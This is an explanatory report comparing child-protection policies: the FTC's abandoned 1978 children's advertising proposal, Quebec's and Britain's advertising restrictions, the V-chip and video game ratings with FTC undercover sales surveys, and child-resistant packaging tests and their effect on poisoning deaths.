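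The opponents also had help from outside the industry. *The Washington Post*, which usually supported the FTC, wrote that the proposal would make the agency "a great national nanny". A federal court disqualified the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, for bias because he had spoken publicly about advertising to children. An appeals court reversed the decision, but he still withdrew from the proceeding.

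In the spring of 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly closed. The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 then barred the agency from using unfairness as the basis for any rule in this proceeding or a substantially similar one. Congress also gave itself a veto over the agency's rules, but the Supreme Court struck down the veto three years later. The FTC could still have tried to write a rule based on deception, but by March 1981 a new chairman opposed the proceeding, and it no longer had enough votes to continue. The FTC ended the proceeding that October.

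### Finding the children in the audience

FTC staff concluded that children aged six and under do not understand the purpose of advertising, but they could not find a way to ban advertising to these children without also banning it for many older viewers.

The staff tried setting a threshold for the share of young children in a program's audience. At 50%, or even 30%, the ban would have covered a single network program, *Captain Kangaroo*. At 20%, it would have covered 24 programs, mostly on weekend mornings. But young children did only 13% of their viewing on weekend mornings, and up to 80% of the audience for those programs would have been older. *I Love Lucy*, a comedy made for adults, was the most popular program among young children.

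The second measure had a similar problem with food. Potato chips and dried fruit stick to the teeth and can do more damage than soft drinks, so a ban based on tooth decay might have covered raisins but not soft drinks. For the third measure, the staff lacked evidence that soft drink commercials changed what children believed about nutrition.

Westen and Beales agree on most of these facts but draw different conclusions from them. Westen says the FTC stopped mainly for political reasons and that better rules were possible. Beales, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau in 2004, says Congress was reacting to a proposal widely seen as overreach, and that lobbying alone would not have produced such a severe response. The legal scholar Luke Herrine disputes Beales's account in an interview with The Capitol Forum. The audience figures support Beales on the first measure as drafted, but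 they don't explain why Congress barred future rules of the same kind, which looks more like punishment.

The episode made the FTC cautious for decades. Congress took more than ten years to reauthorize the agency. Beales and Muris (2015), in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, describe the FTC of the 1970s as trying to be "the second most powerful legislature in Washington" and approve of its later retreat to enforcing basic market rules. When childhood obesity became a political issue in the early 2000s, Beales cited the 1978 proposal as a reason not to ban food advertising and favored industry codes instead.

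Beales's best evidence for such codes comes from the alcohol industry, which had promised not to advertise where half or more of the audience was under 21. The FTC's 1999 report found that only half of the companies complied, but compliance reached 99% by 2003. Beales also warns that a percentage threshold misses many of the programs that reach the most young people, because adults like them too. A company could therefore follow the code and still advertise to millions of teenagers.

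### Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13

Quebec bans commercial advertising directed at children under 13, whatever the product. The ban took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 1989 after a toy company, Irwin Toy, challenged it. Whether an advertisement is directed at children depends on the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where it appears. An advertiser cannot avoid the ban just by choosing a program for families or adults. The regulations allow some advertising to children, such as on packaging and in shop windows.

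The economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis used surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992 to estimate how the ban affected fast-food purchases. They compared Quebec with neighboring Ontario, and because people in the two provinces eat differently for many reasons, they also compared households with and without children, and French-speaking households with English-speaking ones. The ban should have affected French-speaking families with children most, because they mostly watched Quebec stations. English-speaking families could watch channels from Ontario and the United States, where the commercials continued.

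Dhar and Baylis found that Quebec's ban on advertising to children made affected households about 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. Families that did buy it spent about as much as before. They put the total reduction at US$88 million a year, or roughly $13 for each person in Quebec.

The study's surveys began four years after the ban, so it cannot show how the same groups behaved beforehand. If French-speaking parents in Quebec cooked at home more than other parents for cultural reasons, that habit could look like an effect of the ban. The study measured spending on fast food, not children's whole diet or weight, and a family that skipped the burger restaurant may have bought frozen pizza instead. Still, it is unusual among studies of advertising rules because it measured what families bought, and the contrast between the language groups is hard to explain by anything that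 affected all parents in Quebec equally.

### Britain's 2007 limits around children's programs

Britain chose to restrict the advertising of certain products to children instead of all advertising to them. In December 2003 the government asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to consider stronger rules on food advertising because childhood obesity was rising. Ofcom found that television advertising had a modest direct effect on what children liked to eat. The Food Standards Agency developed a scoring system to identify food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar, and this system avoided the trouble the FTC had with defining candy.

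Ofcom phased in the restrictions between April 2007 and January 2009. In their final form, they banned junk-food advertising from children's channels, and from other channels during and around programs made for children or "of particular appeal" to those under 16. Ofcom counted a program as having particular appeal if children's share of its audience was at least 20% higher than their share of the population (an index of 120). It chose this test to intrude as little as possible on adult viewing, according to its *Impact assessment food advertising to children*.

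The index measures children's share of an audience rather than their number. Suppose children make up 15% of the population, so that the rule applies once they are 18% of an audience. The rule covers a cartoon with 200,000 viewers, half of them children. It does not cover a talent show with 10 million viewers if 1.5 million of them are children, although that show reaches 15 times as many children. The consumer group Which? made this complaint in *Ofcom* (2009), pointing out that Coco the Monkey, a cereal mascot, could still appear during *The X Factor*, a talent show popular with children.

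### Two measurements of the same rule

Ofcom judged the restrictions a success. In its final review, it estimated that children saw 37% less junk-food advertising in 2009 than in 2005, close to the 41% it had predicted. Just Food reports that the fall was 52% for children aged 4 to 9 but 22% for those aged 10 to 15. The Drum's *Ofcom 'satisfied' with current HFSS advertising restrictions* (2010) links the smaller fall to older children watching more adult programs.

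Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012) found a much less favorable result in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*. They examined every advertisement on 288 channels available in one English region during a week in October 2006 and a week in July 2009, and weighted each by its length and number of viewers.

| Junk food's share of all advertising seen | October 2006 | July 2009 |
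|---|---|---|
| By children aged 4 to 15 | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| By everyone aged 4 and over | 5.7% | 8.7% |

The change for children was too small to distinguish from chance, even though broadcasters had obeyed the rules almost perfectly. Adams and colleagues found only one broadcast that broke them, and hardly anyone saw it. They concluded that advertisers had probably moved junk-food commercials to times and channels the rules did not cover.

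Both results can be true because the studies started from different dates. Here is an invented example, in which a child sees 1,000 advertisements of all kinds in each period:

| Junk-food advertisements seen | In children's programs | In other programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| October 2006 | 20 | 42 | 62 |
| July 2009 | 2 | 61 | 63 |

There was a fall of 37% between 2005 and 2009, but no real change between October 2006, just before the rules, and 2009, because 19 advertisements elsewhere replaced the 18 that left children's programs.

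Food advertising in children's programs had been falling since 2003, according to Ofcom's *Changes in the nature and balance of television food advertising to children* (2008). But Ofcom called that decline gradual, so it probably does not explain the whole gap. Differences in measurement may explain the rest. In its 2008 review, Ofcom estimated a fall of 34% since 2005, but it had less detailed data for 2005 and identified junk food differently in the two periods. When it applied the older method to both, the fall was 18%. Adams and colleagues used one method throughout, but they compared only two weeks, in different seasons. They also had to estimate the nutritional content of almost half the food advertisements because they could not tell which product each one showed.

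Ofcom's own figures also show signs of displacement. By mid-2008 children saw 63% less junk-food advertising in children's airtime, but 7% more during adult programs on digital channels. The main broadcasters' spin-off channels, such as ITV2, carried 16% of all the junk-food advertising children saw, up from 4%. Such advertising also fell by 35% in adult programs on the main channels, which suggests that displacement was incomplete. The rules probably reduced the amount children saw, but by less than the 37% Ofcom announced. Neither study examined whether children ate better.

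### The 2026 restrictions

Britain has since stopped trying to identify children's programs one by one. According to Pinsent Masons (2026), since January 5, 2026, television and on-demand services may not advertise identifiable "less healthy" products between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and companies may not pay to advertise them online at any hour. Food Manufacture's *What the 2026 less healthy foods regime means for food and drink* (2026) describes this as a move away from protections based on the audience. A commercial for such a product during *The X Factor* at 8 p.m. is now banned, however many adults are watching. The online ban also applies to every viewer, whereas YouTube removes personalized advertising only from videos labeled as made for kids.

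Parliament passed the law in 2022 and meant it to start in January 2023. Nesta's *Mind the gaps* (2026), by a British research foundation, counts eight consultations and four delays. The final version leaves out a great deal:

- Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt.
- A company may advertise its brand if no less healthy product is identifiable.
- Billboards and other outdoor advertising are outside the rules.
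- So are a company's own website, emails and unpaid social media posts.

The brand exemption lets a chocolate company show its name and colors in a 6 p.m. ad as long as an average viewer would not identify a particular bar. Hansard's *Less Healthy Food and Drink* (2025) records the government's decision to make this exemption explicit in the regulations.

According to Retail Gazette's *HFSS ad ban set to affect just 1% of UK food advertising* (2026), Nesta expects the restrictions to affect only about 1% of spending on food advertising. Television has also become a smaller part of the market, with spending on television advertising falling by around 40% in real terms between 2004 and 2024 while outdoor advertising more than tripled. The Food Foundation's *'World leading' junk food advertising ban still allowing businesses to target children* adds that outdoor spending rose by 28% between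 2021 and 2024. This growth came before the ban, so some of it may have had other causes, but companies already had another place to advertise.

Early evidence on companies' behavior is mixed. Campaign's *Winners and losers* (2026) reports research suggesting a sharp drop in television advertising by confectionery, snack and frozen food brands. *LHF advertising after the watershed* (2026), from the media consultancy Ebiquity, found that brands with a wide range of products were adapting, while others were reconsidering whether to use scheduled television at all. Neither source shows how much of these companies' advertising children still see.

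The first rulings by the Advertising Standards Authority, which handles complaints, suggest how companies will adapt. It ruled against two brands and cleared four, including KFC, which had drawn 28 complaints about advertisements that included breaded chicken frying in oil. Lewis Silkin's *Less healthy food ads* (2026) reports KFC's defense that none of the products shown, including its Fillet Burger, counted as high in fat, salt or sugar. If companies respond by improving recipes, the rule may help children even when the number of advertisements stays the same. But children may still ask to go to KFC and order less healthy food if companies only advertise the few items that pass.

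The government began consulting on stronger restrictions in March 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Why we are taking action on less healthy food and drink* (2026). In July, a House of Commons committee concluded that the current rules do not go far enough. Parallel Parliament's *Food* (2026) records a promise to complete the official review of the rules' effects within five years, so it may not appear until 2031.

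### Children's programs and children's audiences

Limits on advertising to children worked better when they covered whatever children actually watched, rather than only programs labeled for children or with an unusually high share of child viewers. Quebec bans advertisements aimed at children during any program, and the ban seems to have worked best where families had few channels from outside the province to watch. Britain's 2007 rule covered children's programs but not most family viewing, so advertisers could comply fully and still reach children. A ban on advertising only in chatbots labeled for children would similarly let advertisers reach children through other chatbots.

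Chile tried both approaches. In 2016 it banned unhealthy food advertising around children's programs and programs with at least 20% of the audience under 14, a threshold not far from Britain's. It also restricted advertisements designed to appeal to children, wherever they ran. Children's exposure fell by 44% to 58%, according to *Associations between exposure to advertising of foods high in fats*, so a limited rule does not always leave children as exposed as Britain's may have done. Chile later added a ban from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better* (Dillman Carpentier, Mediano Stoltze and colleagues, 2023) found that the combination worked better than the earlier restrictions alone.

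Broader limits on advertising to children also keep more advertising from adults, which is a legal problem in the United States. Beales cites a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Court accepted that preventing children from smoking was a compelling aim, but held that the state had restricted too much truthful advertising to adults. An American ban on food commercials before 9 p.m. would face the same objection, and children may legally buy the food.

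## Age ratings and parental controls for television and video games

In the 1990s Congress also backed two measures that left parents to decide what their children watched and played. It ordered television makers to build in the V-chip, a device that blocks programs by their rating, and it pressed video game companies to rate their games by age. Few parents used the V-chip. The game ratings had more effect, largely because big stores began refusing to sell violent games to unaccompanied children.

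### How the V-chip worked

Congress required the V-chip in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, Figliola (2011) explains that the rule applied to new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more from January 2000, and that parents did not have to use the chip. The chip worked by reading ratings, so the television industry wrote a set, which the FCC adopted in March 1998.

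A rating has two parts. The first gives an age level, from TV-Y (suitable for all children) through TV-PG and TV-14 to TV-MA (mature audiences). The second is a set of letters for content: V for violence, S for sexual behavior, L for language, D for suggestive dialogue, and FV for fantasy violence in children's programs. The chip blocks any program whose rating is over the limit the parent has set.

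Choosing those settings was difficult. *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) describes the steps on one RCA model. A parent had to get through at least five menus, which disappeared if the parent paused, then choose among codes, which required knowing what they meant, and finally lock the settings with a password. Several families missed the last step and did not know that their televisions were blocking nothing.

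### Families who received a V-chip television

Jordan and Woodard recruited 150 Philadelphia-area families with children aged 7 to 10 and followed them from November 1999 to November 2000. They randomly assigned the families to three groups. One group received a V-chip television, a lesson in programming it and an explanation of the ratings. The second received the same television and a general tour of its features, including the parental controls menu. The third received money instead. The researchers hid the purpose of the study, and only 11% of parents guessed it.

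| After one year | Television and lesson (58 families) | Television only (52 families) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip switched on | 10% | 6% |
| Tried it, but not on at the end | 26% | 17% |
| Never tried it | 64% | 77% |

Of the 110 families with a new television, 9 had the chip on at the researchers' last visit. Another 24 had tried it; 14 of them got it to work and then turned it off, and 10 could not get it to work. The lesson may have helped a little. Of the 33 families who tried the chip, 21 had been given the lesson and 12 had not, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

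More than a third of the families said their television could not block programs by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. Only five parents knew what the letter D stood for. But among the families who never tried the chip, 32% said they did not need it and 23% said they trusted their children to choose.

In a follow-up with 28 families, the researchers went to each home, programmed the chip themselves as the parents wished, and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, and 16 said they were very likely to keep using it. Most had blocked only TV-MA or TV-14 programs, so their children could still watch their favorite shows.

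This suggests that the setup put off many parents who would have been happy with the result. If televisions had arrived with TV-MA programs already blocked, many families might have left them that way. The evidence is thin, since these mothers had agreed to take part and were only predicting what they would do. No default would have fixed the chip's other limits. The chip did not block news or commercials, and the average family had four televisions, so a determined child could find one without a chip.

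### Survey figures and missing labels

National surveys also found that few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001) reports that 40% of American parents owned a television with a V-chip. Only 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it to block sex or violence. Yet more than half of all parents had consulted the ratings when deciding what their children could watch.

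An Annenberg survey in 2000 produced a higher figure. Two in five parents said they had a V-chip or other blocking device on their sets, and half of those had activated it, according to Deseret News' *V-chips and filters not widely used*. The survey asked about other blocking devices as well as the V-chip, which may explain some of the gap. Parents may also overstate what they do, so the field study is more trustworthy on this point because researchers visited the homes.

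Low V-chip use does not prove that parents had lost control of the television. *Distorting Numbers in the Debate over Parental Controls* (2007) argues that many families prefer household rules to technical controls, while conceding that V-chip use in homes with children was probably still "quite low". In the 2000 Annenberg survey, 88% of parents said they regularly supervised their children's viewing (Woodard, 2000). The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents Say They’re Gaining Control Over Their Children’s Exposure* (2007), a survey of 1,008 parents, found that parents felt more in control of what their children saw, though they still worried about the media in general. But household rules work best when a parent is home, and several parents in the Philadelphia study said the V-chip would be useful once their children were old enough to stay home alone.

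Even parents who learned to use the menus were relying on incomplete labels. *Deciphering the V-Chip* (2002) found that the age levels matched the content of programs reasonably well, but that the vast majority of programs with violence, sexual material or adult language lacked the letters for it. Most of the violence in children's programs also lacked its label. A parent who blocked everything marked V would therefore have let through most violent programs, so blocking by age level was safer.

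### How game ratings became binding

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games, including *Mortal Kombat*, in which the winner of a fight can tear out the loser's spine. Nintendo had insisted on a less gory version for its console, and the bloodier version for Sega's console outsold it. A company that toned down its games on its own could lose customers to a competitor that did not. Lieberman proposed a federal ratings commission in case the industry failed to act, and in 1994 the industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB).

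The ESRB's main ratings are E (everyone), T (13 and over), M (17 and over) and AO (adults only). The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2007) describes how a game was rated. The publisher filled in a questionnaire and sent up to about 45 minutes of footage showing the most extreme scenes. Three raters watched it separately and recommended a rating. They did not play the game, which could last 50 hours or more, so the system depended on publishers to disclose what was in it.

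The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) relied on publishers to disclose what was in their games, which was a weakness. In 2005 an outside programmer released a program that unlocked hidden sex scenes on the disc of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ESRB changed the game's rating from M (Mature) to AO (Adults Only) and later raised its fines for publishers that fail to disclose content. Researchers at Harvard also found violence, drugs and sexual themes in games whose labels did not mention them. The ESRB replied that its labels were never meant to list everything in a game. Still, 64% of parents who knew the system told the FTC that they agreed with the ratings most or all of the time.

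No federal law requires a game to have a rating, but Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft require one from the ESRB, and a publisher needs their license to sell a game for their consoles. They also refuse games rated AO (Adults Only). Most large stores refused AO games too, so publishers cut scenes to get an M (Mature). By 2007 fewer than 0.02% of rated games were AO. Some consumer groups suspected that these refusals also pushed the ratings board, which the industry funds, to give an M to games that deserved an AO.

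The ESRB had less success with advertising. Its code barred advertisements for M-rated games on websites where at least 45% of visitors were under 17, a lenient threshold with the same weakness as Britain's test for junk-food advertising. Even so, when the FTC checked 20 M-rated games released in 2006, it found advertisements for 16 of them on sites that appeared to be over the limit.

### The undercover shoppers

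An M rating keeps a game from a 14-year-old only if a cashier refuses the sale. Starting in 2000, the FTC sent 13- to 16-year-olds into stores and movie theaters without a parent to see whether they could buy things rated or labeled for older people. The table shows the share who succeeded.

| Survey | M-rated games | Tickets to R-rated films | R-rated DVDs | Music with an explicit-content label |
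|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | – | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | – | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| 2005–06 | 42% | about 40% | about 70% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | about 50% | 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

Game stores went from being among the worst at refusing sales to children to being the best, but the figures exaggerate one step of the improvement. The share of children who were able to buy games fell from 42% in the 2005–06 survey to 20% in 2008. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the earlier survey included 100 local and regional stores, which sold to 63% of the children, while national chains sold to 35%. The 2008 survey covered eight national chains and no local stores, so the comparable fall was from 35% to 20%. These surveys don't measure whether small shops improved after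 2006.

### Why the stores changed

One possible reason is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published results for each chain. A head office can order its stores to check ages, but it can't watch every cashier. In 2008 the FTC printed a table in which GameStop sold M-rated games to 6% of the children and Hollywood Video to 40%. Executives at Hollywood Video could see from the table that another chain enforced the rule much better. *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission’s Sixth Follow-up Report* recalls that the agency's first report on how companies marketed violent entertainment surprised even some of their executives.

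Toys "R" Us looks like an example of this effect. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) singled it out for selling to 44% of the children, and in the next survey it sold to 10%. But its 2008 figure was 27%, based on only 15 attempts, so some of these swings may be due to chance.

Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because most of the improvement came before the 2008 tables, and the FTC's announcements of the 2003 and 2005–06 results did not name any chains. The chains were already under some scrutiny, since a coalition of religious investors had been comparing retailers' policies since 2005 and the FTC praised Wal-Mart by name in 2007. Still, naming chains publicly probably contributed more to the later improvement than to its start.

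The same chains refused to sell children games much more often than R-rated DVDs, and publicity doesn't explain that difference either. In 2008 Best Buy refused 80% of the children who tried to buy an M-rated game but only 38% of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published both numbers. The FTC found that in 2012 Target refused all 37 attempts to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children.

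The game industry had built its own system of checks. In late 2003 a retailers' association whose members sold about 85% of games promised to stop selling M-rated games to children under 17. In 2005 the ESRB set up a council of major retailers that agreed to help pay for twice-yearly undercover checks of their own stores. By 2009 seven of the eight big retailers had programmed their registers to prompt cashiers to ask for identification when they scanned an M-rated game, so cashiers no longer had to remember the rule.

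A policy does little without such checks, as music sales show. The industry's label warned of explicit lyrics but set no minimum age. Kmart and Borders had their own policies against selling labeled music to children under 17, but in 2009 the FTC's shoppers bought it there as easily as at other stores.

Game companies also had more to fear from lawmakers. By 2007 six states had passed laws against selling violent games to minors. As the FTC announced its 2008 results, two members of Congress introduced a bill to fine stores $5,000 for ignoring the ratings, Kotaku reported. Refusing children also cost little in lost sales, because M-rated games made up 16% of the games sold in 2008, three-quarters of players were adults, and a child turned away could come back with a parent. All these influences favored compliance during the same years, so the surveys cannot separate their effects.

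### California's ban in the Supreme Court

A 2005 California law banned stores from selling or renting certain violent games to anyone under 18 and required a label reading "18" on the box. The Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* on June 27, 2011.

The majority held that video games are speech and that the law had to pass strict scrutiny because it restricted them based on their content. States may keep sexual material from minors, as the Texas age-check case later confirmed, but the Court refused to create a similar exception for violence, which has long been part of children's stories. In *Hansel and Gretel*, for example, the children bake their captor in an oven.

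California then had to show that the games caused harm and that its law was a precise remedy. The Court found that the studies showed a correlation at best, with small effects much like those of cartoons. The law also did not restrict other violent media, and it let any child have the games if a parent or an uncle bought them. Two of the seven justices in the majority voted against the law only because its definition of a violent game was too vague, and they left open whether a clearer law could be upheld.

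The voluntary system did not face this test because the First Amendment restrains governments, not stores. A store may refuse to sell a game for almost any reason. States could not simply write the industry's ratings into law. A federal court rejected a Minnesota law that relied on them, partly because the law let a private body decide what was illegal. Another court blocked an Illinois requirement that stores display signs explaining the ratings, because the state was dictating the stores' speech.

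The undercover surveys were used as evidence in *Brown*. The majority cited the FTC's 2009 results to show that the voluntary system already kept most children from buying these games, which left little for a law to do. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that a fifth of children could still buy them and warned that stores might slip back once the threat of legislation had gone. In spring 2012, in the first survey after the ruling, 13% of children could buy them, the same as in the last survey before it. That is only a year's evidence, but the registers already had prompts that would have taken some effort to remove.

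### Whether children stopped playing

The FTC's undercover shopper surveys measured sales, but children can get games in other ways. In 2006 the agency surveyed 1,311 parents and 354 children. About 23% of the children named an M-rated game among their favorites, compared with 24% in a similar survey in 2000. Over roughly the same period, the share of undercover shoppers who could buy an M-rated game fell by half.

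The most likely explanation is that parents were buying the games. In 2006, 89% of parents said they usually took part when their child bought or rented a game. Among parents who knew the ratings, 40% let a child under 17 play M-rated games at least sometimes. If a parent reads the label and buys the game anyway, the system has worked as its designers intended, even though the child sees the same violence. Children also had ways to get games without their parents. In 2009, all six retail websites the FTC checked let customers buy M-rated games with gift cards, which a child could buy with cash, and the ESRB had not rated most games for phones.

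Parents used the game ratings much more than the V-chip. In the 2006 survey, 61% of parents whose children played video games said they checked the rating most or all of the time, up from 22% in 2000. The rating is on the front of the box, where parents see it while deciding whether to buy the game. To use the V-chip, parents had to plan ahead, learn a code and get through five menus for a benefit they might never notice.

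The companies' incentives also differed. A television maker met its legal duty by installing the V-chip and lost nothing if nobody switched it on. A game retailer had made a public promise that outsiders could test by sending in a teenager. Self-regulation changed what stores did because a few large companies controlled most sales, they could refuse a child without losing much, and someone kept counting how often they did. The large platforms' recent parental controls are more like the V-chip, unless the companies also have to show how many families use them.

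## Child-resistant packaging

A child-resistant cap needs no setup by a parent, unlike the V-chip. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 makes the companies that package medicines and household chemicals responsible for child-resistant packaging. Researchers have tried to estimate the Act's effect on children's deaths, which they have done for few other child-protection rules.

### From candy aspirin to the 1970 act

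In the 1950s children swallowed low-dose, flavored aspirin more often than any other drug, according to Bunk's *‘Candy Aspirin,’ Safety Caps, and the History of Children’s Drugs*. The flavor made it easier for parents to give tablets to feverish children, but it also tempted healthy children to finish the bottle. The American Academy of Pediatrics soon documented a dramatic increase in aspirin poisoning among young children.

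Jay Arena, a pediatrician at Duke University, pressed drug companies to develop a safety cap. In 1958 St. Joseph aspirin became the first drug sold with one, according to Duke University Libraries, but no law required other companies to do the same.

Public health officials relied mostly on advice to parents, but advice to lock up medicine works only if every adult in the house follows it every time. The first American poison control center opened in 1953, and the country has held National Poison Prevention Week every year since 1962. The free-market think tank FEE points out that poisonings fell gradually from the 1950s. But after a decade of annual campaigns, accidental poisoning still killed 216 children under five in 1972 (Bragg, 2025, *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*).

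Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in December 1970. It lets the government require child-resistant packaging for a household substance after finding that children need the protection and that suitable packaging is feasible. The Food and Drug Administration first required it for aspirin and some other drugs in 1972, and the requirement began to apply to oral prescription drugs in 1974. By then the new Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had taken over the program. The list now has about 30 categories, including turpentine, iron pills and mouthwash.

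The regulator is not allowed to require a particular design. A company can use a cap that turns only when pushed down, a blister pack or a new design, as long as the package passes the test.

### Testing a package on children

The federal rules, which appear in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, describe the test in detail, down to the tester's words.

1. The testers recruit 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, from at least five sites.
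2. A tester seats two children in a familiar place, such as their nursery school, hands each an identical package and says, "Please try to open this for me." The tester may not offer a reward or call it a game. The children have five minutes, and they may bang the package on the floor or watch each other.
3. If either child has not succeeded, the tester opens another package in front of them once, at normal speed and without explaining how.
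4. The children get five more minutes. If either has not tried using their teeth, the tester tells them that they may.
5. The testers count the children who opened the package. At least 85% must have failed to open it before the demonstration, and at least 80% by the end. If the result with 50 children is too close to call, the testers add groups of 50, up to a total of 200.
6. One hundred adults aged 50 to 70 try the package, one at a time. At least 90 of them must open it within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within one minute. Adults who also cannot manage two ordinary packages do not count.

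Blister packs have a different definition of failure because one pill may not endanger a child. A child defeats the pack by getting at more than eight pills, or fewer if that number could seriously harm a 25-pound child.

Here is an invented example with two caps:

| | Cap A | Cap B |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 children: opened within 5 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| First 50 children: opened within 10 minutes | 8 | 16 |
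| Result | Too close to call | Fails, because 15 or more opened it |
| All 100 children: opened within 5 minutes | 8 (limit 10) | – |
| All 100 children: opened within 10 minutes | 13 (limit 15) | – |
| Adults who succeeded | 93 of 100 | – |
| Final result | Passes | Fails |

Cap B did slightly better than cap A until the tester opened one in front of the children. Twelve of them then copied the tester. The demonstration matters because children at home watch their parents open bottles. A cap that no child could open would still fail if 11 of the 100 adults could not use it.

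The limits are stricter for small groups, so that a cap is less likely to pass by chance. A cap passes with the first 50 children only if at most three open it within five minutes and at most five within ten minutes. Before 1995, every test needed 200 children, according to the Federal Register (1995).

The adult panel also changed that year. It had consisted of people aged 18 to 45, so a cap could pass even if many 65-year-olds struggled with it. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* explains that people would use child-resistant packaging more if the caps were easier for adults to use.

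Companies must send the CPSC a sample of each type of package, but the rules only recommend that they send their test results. The CPSC has hired contractors to run its own tests, although former staff fear recent cuts have left the agency weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

### Deaths before and after the caps

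Bragg gives these figures for accidental poisoning deaths among American children under five:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per million children |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 216 | 12.64 |
| 1974 | 135 | 8.20 |
| 1980 | 73 | 4.47 |
| 1990 | 49 | 2.60 |
| 2000 | 28 | 1.48 |
| 2010 | 28 | 1.39 |
| 2018 | 17 | 0.86 |
| 2021 | 59 | 3.13 |
| 2022 | 97 | 5.23 |
| 2023 | 90 | 4.87 |

Deaths fell by 92% between 1972 and 2018, but that figure overstates the caps' effect. Poisonings were already declining before the act, and deaths had fallen by 38% by 1974, the year prescription drugs first needed the caps. The figures also include some deaths that no cap could have prevented. Qin (2020) notes in *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities From 1972 Through 2018* that they may cover illegal drugs, food poisoning and wild mushrooms. Qin also notes that changes in how officials classify deaths make figures from before and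 after 1999 hard to compare.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, tried to separate the effect of the caps from the existing decline in deaths. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996), he calculated the yearly death rate from these drugs among children under five from 1964 to 1992, covering ten years before the requirement and 19 years after it began. He then used a statistical model to project what the death rate would have been without the caps, accounting for how many prescription drugs Americans used and the long-term improvement in safety.

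The actual rate was about 45% below the projection, a difference of 1.4 deaths per million children a year. With roughly 17.5 million children under five, that means about 24 fewer deaths a year, or 460 over the whole period, with a statistical margin of error from about 280 to 640. In a separate study of aspirin, Rodgers estimated that the caps reduced the death rate by 34%. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* gives a staff estimate of about 700 lives saved since the early 1970s for aspirin and prescription drugs combined.

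Rodgers worked for the agency that enforces the rule. He had no comparison group because the whole country got the caps at the same time, so his estimate is only as good as his projection. But he did allow for the most obvious alternative explanation, that deaths were falling anyway.

### The lulling effect

The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that safety caps had made parents careless. Some parents would find the caps a nuisance and leave them off. Others would believe the bottle was childproof and stop putting it out of reach. Parents who had relaxed about aspirin might also relax about medicines that had no safety cap.

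Viscusi looked at how often children swallowed these products and found that the 1972 requirement had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, and that the trend in poisonings from painkillers as a group had shifted upward. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he reported no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps and more poisonings from related products without them. He conceded that he could not separate the effect of the regulation from other changes in behavior during the 1970s.

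Some retellings have exaggerated these findings. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* says Viscusi estimated that the rule killed an additional 3,500 children a year. That cannot be right, since all accidental poisonings killed 216 young children in 1972. The number probably refers to additional poisonings, which children nearly always survive.

### Which account fits the evidence

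Rodgers counted deaths and Viscusi counted poisonings, so both could be right. A child who struggles with a cap for several minutes may still swallow two tablets before a parent walks in, but without the cap the same child might have swallowed 40. Either case would count as one poisoning, though the larger dose is more likely to kill.

Bragg estimates that American emergency rooms treated 67,000 children under five for accidental poisoning in 2023. Ninety children under five died of it that year. Blood pressure drugs and acetaminophen (the painkiller in Tylenol) were among the most common causes, although both normally have to come in child-resistant packages. The packaging therefore does not stop all children from swallowing medicine.

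The results for aspirin are harder to reconcile. Rodgers found a 34% reduction in deaths, while Viscusi found no significant effect on poisonings. One explanation for Viscusi's result is that careless parents left the caps off, but the bottles may also have been at fault. *Comparison of large and small child-resistant containers* (Kresel, Lovejoy and colleagues, 1982) found that in more than half of the reported cases involving children's aspirin, a young child had opened a closed bottle with their teeth, compared with 5% of cases involving larger vitamin bottles.

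Rodgers's aspirin result has its own weakness, because aspirin deaths would have fallen even without safety caps if families had stopped keeping aspirin at home. In the 1980s doctors and the media warned parents that aspirin was associated with Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous childhood illness, and *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings* examines how those warnings affected aspirin use. The CPSC's estimate of lives saved adjusts for changes in consumption, but such adjustments are never perfect.

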